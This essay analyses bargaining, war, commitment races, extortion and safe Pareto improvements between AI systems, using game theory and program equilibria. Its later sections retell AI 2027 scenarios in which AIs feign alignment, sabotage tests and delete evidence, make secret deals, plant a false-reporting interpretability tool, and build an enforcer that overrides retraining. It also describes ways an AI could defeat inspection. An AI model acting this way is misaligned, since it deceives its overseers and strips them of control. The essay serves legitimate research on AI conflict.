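If no single plan suits both parties better than acting separately, they can draw lots over whose plan to follow, or one can follow the other's plan in return for a payment. Either method can produce a deal that both accept, even when one side or the other would refuse each plan on its own. Ord finds that payments usually do better than lotteries.

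Humans rarely make trades based on moral differences, which Ord finds striking given how much they trade because their tastes differ. Before the 2012 American election, a website called Repledge planned to let Democrats and Republicans send matching donations to charity instead of to opposing campaigns, but it closed before anyone had made a trade, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. One obstacle is the need for what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, and a contract cannot prove that. AIs would have the same doubt about each other, and each would have a reason to exaggerate how much it was giving up.

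Forethought is more hopeful about the future, because superintelligent delegates could search for deals with very little effort. In one of the essay's examples, a majority wants a pleasant, fairly conventional utopia, and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, so each group gets a future it considers close to the best possible.

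Parties who want the same matter may still find a use for it that serves them both, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose two AIs own 100 units of matter each, and a unit turned into an AI's favourite thing is worth 1 to it and nothing to the other. Working alone, each gets 100. If they turn all 200 units into a hybrid worth 0.9 per unit to each of them, each gets 180. If the hybrid is worth only 0.4 per unit, each gets 80 and would do better alone. In this case, the hybrid has to be worth more than half as much per unit to each AI as its own favourite thing.

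Goals that require something very specific are unlikely to pass this test. Forethought therefore expects little gain from trade between views that value every extra unit of resources equally, regardless of where or when it comes, because each view probably has its own best use of matter. Two such views may even gain less from trade if they are similar than if they are different. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but honour different gods, and no act of worship serves both, so either of them could strike a better bargain with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. This is a problem for a multipolar singleton because the AIs most often feared, those with simple, unlimited goals, may have the least to offer one another beyond what they save by not fighting.

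### Is there enough space for everyone?

If Turchin and Denkenberger are right that space is boundless, AIs would hardly need to bargain over matter, since even those that want unlimited amounts of it would never run short.

However, only a finite number of stars are within reach. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) calculated how fast a technologically mature civilisation could settle the universe. Because the universe is expanding, a probe can only ever reach matter within about 5 gigaparsecs, or 16 billion light years. An AI with modest wants would have no reason to fight over such an enormous amount of matter, but an AI whose utility rises with every extra star would still want its neighbour's share. The argument from abundant space therefore works well for AIs with limited goals but poorly for those with unlimited goals, which it was supposed to accommodate.

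How much an AI can reach also depends on how fast it travels. According to Sandberg's figures, the expansion of the universe limits a probe launched once at half the speed of light to about 1.24 gigaparsecs, compared with 4.71 at the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the slower probe can reach only about 2% as much of the universe. Higher speeds take more energy, so an AI that seizes its neighbours' energy before launch may gain far more than the energy itself.

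Sandberg considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If each knows what the other is doing, the group with more resources can take everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations, gives them more energy, and arrives first. The weaker group could send fewer, faster probes to a few choice targets, but the stronger one could copy that. Secrecy would help the weaker group. So would a practical speed limit, such as one set by collisions with dust, because extra energy gives no advantage once both sides have reached the limit. A large enough head start can be permanent, because the leader can settle galaxies that the expansion of space has put beyond the latecomer's reach.

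An AI may be quite safe in a region it has already settled. Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing a claimed region, because the owner could burn up its resources before the invader got them. This would deter anyone who is only after resources, since the invader would use up some of its own on the expedition and get nothing back. If Sandberg is right, space makes war less attractive after settlement but more attractive before it, while all the launch sites are still close together and whoever gets out first keeps what it finds.

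Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) explains how such a race could use up the resources at stake. Colonists land at a star, grow, and send out "seeds" to found new colonies. Nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, so whoever reaches a star first gets it. Colonies differ in their values and choose their own strategies. Those that pause to enjoy their resources fall behind, and after enough generations the only colonists left at the front are those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, which leaves them nothing to spare. A colony at the front launches a great many seeds, and on average only one survives to found another colony. These colonists would convert the resources of space into speed, whatever their ancestors had valued.

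Sandberg notes that this result depends on short hops and many generations, which give selection time to work. In his own scenario, probes fly directly to distant galaxies, so there are few generations and selection pressure could be much weaker. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the colonists' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom points out that a singleton could supply that coordination.

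A multipolar singleton would probably have to divide up space before its members set out to settle it. Hanson thinks that property rights would be especially hard to enforce against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. But the members may have plenty of time to negotiate. Sandberg calculates that for a destination a billion light years away, delaying the launch by a year is worthwhile if it makes the craft faster by only a billionth of the speed of light. AIs whose technology was still improving would therefore lose little by waiting. However, a weaker AI might be tempted to launch early and in secret, because delay favours whoever has more resources.

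Distance also doesn't help an AI whose goal concerns what others do everywhere. An AI that wants no conscious being to suffer anywhere isn't satisfied if a crueller AI moves to another galaxy, and might prefer to keep it close enough to watch. Trade can help if the crueller AI has no great interest in suffering and causes it only because it is convenient, since a small payment may be enough to make it stop. Forethought expects that a minority who cared about digital minds could buy much better treatment for them this way if the improvement were cheap.

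### When would war be the better choice?

A most obviously has no reason to trade when it is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, because war then gives it everything. If victory is only very likely, some deals are still better than war for both sides, but they leave the weaker side little. Suppose that A has a 92% chance of winning, like the confident leader in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, and that fighting would lose A the equivalent of 1% of the resources and B 5%. Both sides would then prefer a deal that gives A between 91% and 97% of the resources, which leaves B with at most 9%. B should still take such a deal, because it could expect only 3% from war.

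If A is certain to defeat B, the difference in their goals gives A no reason to hold back. A would trade distant matter for near matter only because B owns some of the near matter. After conquering B, A would own both, and B would have nothing left to trade. Humans facing superhuman AIs might well be in B's position.

War can also be as good as any deal for AIs whose goals are directly opposed. Forethought gives the example of people who want more galaxy-sized works of art than their rivals have. If two AIs each care only about being ahead of the other, every improvement for one is a loss for the other, and a war that destroys half of what each owns leaves neither worse off by its own standards. But this requires complete opposition. Rebecca and Christopher could trade despite their quarrel over guns because both valued Oxfam. AIs with unrelated final goals would rarely be complete opposites.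 An AI that wants to prove theorems, for example, wants the atoms that paperclips are made of but doesn't object to paperclips themselves.

In the last case, the AIs have a taste for gambling. Suppose that the utility of a share x is x², so that half of the resources is worth only a quarter as much as all of them. An AI might value resources this way if its favourite project needed nearly all the matter available. If each AI has an even chance of winning and fighting lowers its utility by 0.1, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Alternative peaceful split would have to give each of them at least 63% of the resources to match that, which is impossible. Fearon compares a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception, because most leaders want to keep the power they have. We have less reason to assume that an AI would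 be so cautious. Yet even these two AIs could do better than war by tossing a coin for all of the resources, which would be worth 0.5 to each of them, provided that the loser then handed over everything it owned without a fight.

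## How could bargaining between AIs break down?

A coin toss for all the resources works only if the loser keeps its word. The loser would get nothing by handing everything over, but can still expect 0.4 by fighting. Each AI can foresee this, so neither has much reason to agree to the toss. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides want a deal but cannot make it because one of them will later have a reason to break it.

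Fearon argues that only two mechanisms can explain why rational states miss the peaceful deals in the bargaining range: commitment problems and private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to lie about them. Powell argues that indivisible prizes are also a commitment problem, because drawing lots for them works only if the loser gives up the prize. Greater intelligence would help AIs settle a dispute over such a prize only if it helped the loser keep its word.

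Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that even very capable AIs might not find a way round both of Fearon's mechanisms, and so might not avoid costly conflicts. They call a conflict costly if every party would have preferred some other outcome. They wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst outcomes advanced AI could cause.

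### Bluffing

Suppose AI B does not know how strong AI A is. A would win a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and each side would lose 0.1 of the disputed resources by fighting. B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A will accept a share of at least 0.7 if it is strong, or at least 0.3 if it is weak.

If B offers 0.7, it is sure of peace and keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when A is weak, but when A is strong they go to war and B can expect only 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1. If B thinks there is a 25% chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55 on average, which is more than 0.3. B therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 25% risk of war. It would do the same whenever it thought the chance that A is strong was below two thirds.

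A strong A could prevent the war by proving its strength. Claiming to be strong would not work, because a weak A would make the same claim to get 0.7.

Greater intelligence has no clear effect on whether AIs misjudge each other's strength, since it makes them better at both estimating strength and faking it. Transparency helps much more. If an AI can open itself to inspection, it will do so when it is strong, so its rival can conclude that it is probably weak if it refuses. But revealing an advantage can destroy it. An AI that plans to attack through an unknown flaw in its rival's software cannot reveal the flaw without letting the rival repair it.

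Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* argues that private information is often a poor explanation for long wars. Fighting shows each side how strong the other is, so a war that began with a bluff should end once both have learned enough to make a deal. AIs may not have time to learn this if one can permanently disable the other in the first week.

### When the balance of power is about to change

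Two AIs that know everything about each other can still go to war if one of them is getting weaker. Suppose they share resources worth 1 in each of four periods. The declining AI has a 0.5 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.2 chance in any later period. The winner of a war gets the resources in all remaining periods, but the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 for each of those periods. During peace, the rising AI proposes how to divide each period's resources.

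If the declining AI attacks at once, it can expect

4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.6.

If it waits, war will be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period from the second period on, so the rising AI will offer it no more than 0.1. Even if the rising AI gives up everything in the first period, peace is worth at most

1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3

to the declining AI, so it attacks.

The rising AI can also expect 1.6 from the war, so together they lose 0.8 of the 4 available. Both would do better if the declining AI got 0.45 in every period, for a total of 1.8, and the rising AI got the other 2.2. The rising AI would promise this, but from the second period on it would have no reason to keep the promise, because its weakened rival would settle for 0.1.

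Neither AI in this example is ignorant or mistaken, so greater intelligence would not prevent the war. It would only let the declining AI foresee its decline sooner. Transparency could even cause the war by revealing that a rival was about to make a breakthrough.

The speed of the change matters a great deal. Suppose the declining AI's chance of winning still ends at 0.2 but falls by 0.1 per period. The rising AI can then keep the peace with the following payments:

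| Period | Declining AI's chance of winning | What war from then on is worth to it | Its share of that period's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At every stage the declining AI gets as much from peace as from war, and the rising AI ends up with 2.4 instead of 1.6. No promise is necessary, because each transfer is worth making when it is due. But a fast takeoff is dangerous because if one AI's capability doubles every week, the balance of power may change more in a single step than any transfer can make up for. The rising AI could avoid the war by slowing its growth, if it could show its rival that it had.

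Commitment problems can also arise when power is stable. Suppose that whichever AI strikes first has a 70% chance of winning, and that each side's losses from war equal 10% of the resources in dispute. Each AI then needs at least 60% of the resources to make waiting worthwhile, so no division can satisfy both. Concessions can also create a commitment problem if they affect future strength. An AI that gives up a tenth of its data centres to avoid a war today will be weaker in the next dispute, and its rival cannot easily commit to not asking for more.

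*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's analysis to the struggle over AI itself. It concludes that both mechanisms contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and that commitment problems contribute more.

A university lecture outline, *The Causes of War*, lists the costs of peace as another reason for rational parties to fight. Suppose two evenly matched AIs each get 0.5 per period but must use 0.2 of it to guard against the other. Peace is then worth 0.3 per period to each. A war that uses up 0.1 per period and ends the need for guards is worth more, at 0.4. An order that needs resource-intensive mutual surveillance could fail for this reason, even if everyone trusted the figures.

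### Commitment races

AIs that become better at making binding commitments could still fail to reach a bargain, because they can commit to threats as easily as to promises.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. If a rival has already bound itself to take 60% of what is at stake or fight, such an agent accepts the remaining 40% because it prefers that to war, even if the rival acted out of malice. Each side therefore wants to bind itself first, and Kokotajlo warns that commitments made too soon can end in disaster.

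Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how this could happen. Two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's.

Suppose the resource is worth 100, a war leaves each AI with 20, and two AIs that both wait will split the resource equally. An AI's payoffs are then:

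| | Rival commits to 60 | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit to 60** | 20 | 60 |
| **Wait** | 40 | 50 |

Committing is the better choice for an AI if it thinks the chance that its rival commits is below one third. If each AI puts that chance at 20%, both commit and they go to war. War can happen even when their beliefs are accurate: if each commits with a probability of one third and both know this, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they go to war one time in nine.

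One fix is for each AI to commit to 60% unless it finds that its rival has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni argues that a rival who knew about this exception could exploit it by demanding more, which gives the AI a reason to leave it out.

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni adds another move, which is to refuse to look at the other side's commitments. If Bob knows that Alice cannot see his commitments, he cannot use them to influence her and has less reason to make them. Alice might therefore block information about them until she is ready to make a more sophisticated commitment of her own. This is risky, because Bob may do the same. Transparency in such a race shortens the delay in which both sides can blunder, but it also makes an AI easier to pressure.

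An AI clever enough to be dangerous may still not be clever enough to stay out of commitment races, because skill at problems it can solve on its own does not guarantee skill at this one. AIs might also commit early, before thinking the matter through, or inherit bad commitments from their human developers. A compulsory waiting period could help by letting each AI withdraw its commitment after seeing the others', but the AIs might then race to commit to what they would do when the period ended.

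### Extortion

Some commitments are worth making only because carrying them out would hurt someone. Suppose AI B can destroy an archive that is worth 10 to AI A. B would lose 1 by destroying it, and demands 4 from A to leave it alone. If A believes the threat, it is better off giving up the 4. If A refuses, B gains nothing by destroying the archive, so A should believe the threat only if B has bound itself to carry it out.

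A can protect itself in the same way, by binding itself never to pay. If B sees this in time, it has no reason to make the threat. If both bind themselves before either sees what the other has done, B destroys the archive, A loses 10 and B loses 1.

Extortion can have worse results than an ordinary war. Soldiers fighting over territory destroy things as a side effect, but an extortionist threatens whatever its victim would hate most. Threats against humans can give it leverage over an AI that cares about human welfare, but not over one that cares only about theorems.

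Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that an AI can try to do what its overseers want and still get into a conflict they would not endorse. The AI may be bad at cooperating, or it may misunderstand the overseers' preferences that matter for cooperation.

### Rival ideas of a fair split

Two AIs can also clash when neither means to bully the other. In the earlier example of near and distant matter, A got 80 of the 100 distant units under the rule of equal gains, and B got 40 under the rule of largest total utility. If A insists on the first rule and B on the second, their claims add up to 120 units, 20 more than there are. Both rules are defensible, and greater intelligence may only help each AI argue better for the rule it prefers.

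In a more alarming case from DiGiovanni, two agents negotiate over the values of a superintelligence they will build together. One demands a 50% share for its values, whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less.

An AI can discourage excessive demands without always refusing them. Under a policy proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI that considers 50% fair would accept a rival's demand for 60% with a probability just below 5/6. If failure leaves both with nothing, the rival can expect slightly less than 50% on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than 50%. But the negotiation fails slightly more than one time in six. If the rival demanded 80%, the AI would have to accept with a probability just below 5/8, and more than a third of negotiations would fail. The further apart the AIs' ideas of fairness are, the more often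 negotiations fail under this policy.

### Safe Pareto improvements

AIs that cannot agree on how to divide something may still agree on a less destructive way to disagree. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) look for changes that are sure to be Pareto improvements however the parties would otherwise have bargained. In their example, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia leave a dispute to their representatives, Alice and Bob. Even if both are brilliant strategists, each may hold out for a different settlement, and the result may be war.

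*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two parties who would by default fight over a territory tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead. Each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. With the odds and losses of the earlier bargaining example, the lottery is worth 0.1 more than the war to each side. Neither side has to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness. The AIs could also simulate the war and honour the result, as armies have sometimes let two champions fight in their place.

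Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply the idea to Chicken, a game in which each of two players can dare or swerve. Both want to be the only one to dare, and it is a catastrophe if both do. The players bind themselves to play the game on paper first and then to take real actions that depend on the result:

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
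|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The game on paper is therefore strategically the same as the original, and a player who would have dared before has the same reason to dare now. If the players behave the same way in both games, the agreement leaves neither worse off, whatever they choose. This holds even if they disagree about what would have happened without it.

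The extra value comes from the second player sometimes conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would never concede on its own, but under the agreement the first player gives it part of the gain in return.

To see how often such agreements are possible, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But it also tended to make agreeing on which improvement to adopt harder, because payments give the players another thing to bargain over.

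Outsiders can help when the two players have no spare value to share. In one version of Chicken, the players' payoffs total −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. The players agree in advance that if both choose to dare, they will avoid the real collision, take an outcome worth 6 in total, and pay 24 to an outsider who holds a security. Each player still ends up with −9, so the incentives do not change. They sell the security beforehand and split the price. If each dares with probability 1/6, the security is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 to the buyer. If the buyer pays that much, the players' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6.

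The scheme works only if the buyer cannot influence the game and the sale does not change the players' choices. A world of many AIs would have plenty of possible buyers, but two superintelligences in a standoff might find nobody else rich enough to buy.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal protects against extortion by giving the extortionist something harmless to threaten. Suppose AI A builds a successor that cares about A's archive and, slightly more, about a meaningless file. AI B will threaten to delete the file rather than destroy the archive if the successor is just as likely to give in to either threat and deleting the file is a little easier. B can extract as much as before, but if the successor refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses only the file.

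B must believe that the successor will respond to threats against the file. If B has doubts, DiGiovanni suggests that A could make the switch more attractive to B by responding equally to threats that are much easier for B to carry out. The successor doesn't have to care about the file, as long as it reliably makes the same concessions as if it did.

DiGiovanni thinks that surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Suppose A instead locks in its demands for every future negotiation and only then adopts the surrogate goal. When it sets those demands, A knows that any threats will target the file, which it doesn't yet care about, so it has little to lose by demanding too much. A successor that already cares about the file would be more careful.

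### Would AIs adopt these remedies?

A safe Pareto improvement protects the parties from the full harm of conflict, which can make them more reckless. In the earlier commitment race, if a lottery worth 50 to each AI replaces the war that was worth 20, committing to 60 becomes better than waiting, whatever the rival does. This is harmless if both AIs honour the lottery, but an AI that has raised its demands is more likely to end up in a real war with a rival that has refused to take part.

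DiGiovanni considers two rules to prevent this. Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. Under the stricter rule, foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known from the start that its counterpart would not join. An AI that demands 60% from everyone follows the first rule, but it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that its counterpart would refuse to join. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter rule is necessary.

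The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and this could reproduce the original quarrel. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for AIs that act through programs able to read one another's code. They illustrate the problem with two AI assistants that are arranging a meeting:

| Slot | Value to the first assistant's employer | Value to the second assistant's employer |
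|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't take place. A renegotiation program makes the same demand as before, but if the demands clash, it announces a set of fallback outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. The assistants could fall back on the third slot, for instance.

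Each assistant can safely offer this fallback because it gives the rival no more than the rival would have got by giving in, so it doesn't reward stubbornness. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players always have reason to use programs that guarantee them at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome, which is 1 for each employer in the meeting example. They also show that players may lack the incentive to go beyond this minimum.

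The guarantee can be weak. If two AIs are dividing a resource, one efficient outcome is that the rival takes all of it, so the guaranteed minimum is what an AI would have after surrendering everything. This is still valuable against a doomsday device or a threat of torture, which would leave the victim worse off than surrender, but it does little for an AI that wants a decent share.

The proof assumes that the players choose their programs independently, that each can read the other's code exactly, and that each is sure its rival will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now doubts some of these assumptions. A rival might react to a crude signal, such as whether an AI uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against AIs that do. The algorithm behind the guarantee also needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.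 Offering the fallback only to rivals that have not raised their demands seems to solve this, but he has yet to confirm that the mathematics works. Another obstacle, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, is that an AI's decision whether to take part may signal how aggressive it is.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld try to use weaker assumptions. They study safe improvements based on promises whose violation can be discovered afterwards, so nobody has to verify a program in advance.

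DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but fears that the AIs or their developers could rule these out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed the humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by allowing surrogate goals without approval when no human is available. DiGiovanni also reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even with a lot of explanation.

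None of these remedies would help the declining AI much in the four-period example. Suppose it agrees to a simulated war in the first period and wins. If the rising AI keeps its weapons, it would gain 3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 2.1 from a real war in the second period and nothing from honouring the simulation. The declining AI can foresee this, so it will either insist that the loser disarm at once or fight the real war while it still has even odds.

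## How could AIs make their promises binding?

The rising AI in the four-period example could not prevent war with a promise, because nothing would have stopped it from breaking the promise later. Humans can make a promise binding by signing a contract that a court will enforce. Two superintelligences have no court above them, but they are software, which gives them options that humans lack. They could read each other's code before they act, write a third AI to enforce the deal, or replace themselves with one AI that pursues some of what each of them wanted.

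### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose two AIs have agreed to dismantle their weapons. Each must now decide, once and without seeing what the other does, whether to cooperate by dismantling them or defect by secretly keeping them. An AI's payoffs are:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the classic model of failed cooperation, each of two AIs gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and get a payoff of 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. This version has only one round, so neither AI can punish the other later for defecting.

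In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects if they differ. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

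Tennenholtz proved that programs can enforce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself, which is 1 in this game. Some of these outcomes are unfair. Suppose A always cooperates and B cooperates only half the time. A then gets 1.5 on average and B gets 4. If B's program defects against every program except the one that accepts these terms, A does better to accept than to refuse and get 1. Readable code can make a deal binding, but it does not help the AIs choose a fair one, and it could start a commitment race over who publishes a program first.

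Matching code is also a fragile basis for peace. One extra space in either file makes the two programs differ, and both then defect. AIs from different companies would never match.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Barász and colleagues, uses proof instead of matching. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its rival will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

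FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. When two copies play each other, both cooperate, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. This is not obvious, since one might expect both copies to search for a proof, fail to find one and defect.

Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone who reads the code can therefore prove that

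if P is provable, then P is true.

Suppose two programs each cooperate if they find a proof that the other will cooperate, and let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) can prove that conditional statement, "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

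The theorem can be proved, although it looks circular. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which logicians can construct to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P. If P is provable, FairBot's code guarantees that P is true. So if L is provable, then P is true. This is what L states, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

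A cheat cannot exploit FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its rival will too, so it never gets 0 as long as its axioms prove nothing false. Its rival can get 3 by being provably cooperative and at most 1 otherwise. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument that two FairBots cooperate and that neither player gains by switching to another program. The two programs do not have to be copies. Barász and colleagues point out that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems.

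So far FairBot has had unlimited time. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch limited how long it may search for a proof. With a very low limit, it cannot complete any proof, and both copies defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem which shows that they cooperate once the limit is high enough, even though it seems consistent for both to search to the end, find nothing and defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since produced a machine-checked proof of this kind of cooperation.

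One weakness of FairBot is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barász and colleagues consider this a serious problem. Their program PrudentBot avoids it by also requiring proof that the rival would defect against a program that always defects. In a society of AIs, defecting against unconditional cooperators would not be merely greedy. Members who cooperate with everyone, including cheats, reward cheating, and PrudentBot gives them a reason to stop.

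### Why reading a real AI is harder

FairBot is a few lines long, and anyone can see what it does. Today's AIs are neural networks containing billions or trillions of numbers. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 of how superhuman AI might arrive, says in a note that nobody can look inside such a network and read off its goals. Researchers have to work more like psychologists, watching what the network does in different situations and running experiments on it.

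Simulation might get round this problem. Caspar Oesterheld has proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its rival and copies the rival's move. If two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, and so on. Each layer has a 5% chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain lasts about 20 layers on average, and both programs cooperate. An AI could use this method on a network it can run but not understand. However, the network must not be able to distinguish simulations from real interactions, or it could cooperate in simulations and defect in real interactions.

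A superintelligence might also be much better than humans at understanding another AI. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel to *AI 2027*, the American government has two AIs examine each other. Elara-3 is aligned, while Agent-4 is secretly working against humans. Each gets the other's complete memory and records of its output, and within a week they run hundreds of tests. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is dangerous. But Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its records, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous.

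If this story is realistic, two AIs might be able to verify each other's intentions but not prove them to anyone else. That would be a problem for a large multipolar singleton, because a weaker member would have to trust a stronger one's account of who had broken the rules.

Inspection can also fail if an AI examines the wrong program. In a program game, a neutral computer runs exactly the programs the players submit. A real AI could show its rival a peaceful program and leave a different one in charge of its weapons. It could also keep its own promise but secretly build a successor that never made the promise.

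Even an honest AI might refuse to be inspected, because an inspector that can read its entire network can also copy it and search it for weaknesses to attack. The AI would have to give up some of its security before it knew whether the treaty would hold.

### Consensus-1, an enforcer built by both sides

In *AI 2027*, two superintelligences solve these problems by building a third. This happens in one of the scenario's two endings, where an American company slows down to make its AI safe. By June 2028, America has a superintelligence called Safer-4, which is aligned with its makers, and China has one called DeepCent-2, which only pretends to be aligned with its own.

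The humans try inspection first. American diplomats offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China gives them the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests that Safer-4 has designed and China can run in its own data centres. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security for those data centres.

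In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it does not care about China. It wants to gather power and computers and pursue its research throughout space. Safer-4 and America are stronger, so the two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of those resources.

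Neither AI trusts the other to honour this deal, so together they design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce it. That priority overrides any later orders and any attempt to retrain Consensus-1. The two AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with them. To win the humans' consent, the AIs offer them a public peace treaty that relies on the same enforcement. Safer-4 tells the White House about the secret deal, but DeepCent-2 tells China only about the public one.

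The replacement takes several months, and either side could break the agreement before it is complete. Suppose that 30% of each side's computers are running the new AI when one side reneges. That side would have to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own computers that now enforce the treaty. Cheating therefore becomes harder as the replacement goes on, and the agreement is most vulnerable at the beginning, when few new chips are in place. In the scenario, both sides replace their chips at the same pace so that neither gains an advantage, and they can make cheating harder sooner by replacing their most important chips first.

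The two sides do not have to find every old chip. Once a large majority of the chips in each country run Consensus-1, anyone who wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war at home. This is a great advantage over mutual inspection, which a single hidden copy could defeat.

### What the builders would have to verify

The hardest thing to verify is what Consensus-1 would do. An AI that knew how to give a successor any goal could presumably give it the goal of enforcing a treaty. But each side would also have to make sure that its rival had not given the new AI a secret loyalty. Building Consensus-1 together helps, because each side can check every step and they can choose a design that is easier to inspect than their own. Still, in the sequel, the AIs are only fairly certain that they have built their deal into Consensus-1's goals.

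The two sides would also need inspection tools they trusted. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, where the American company keeps racing, an AI called Agent-5 builds a tool for reading a model's thoughts. As Kokotajlo and Lifland explain, the tool gives correct answers in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Two AIs of similar ability could each bring their own tools, unlike humans who depended on one of the AIs for theirs.

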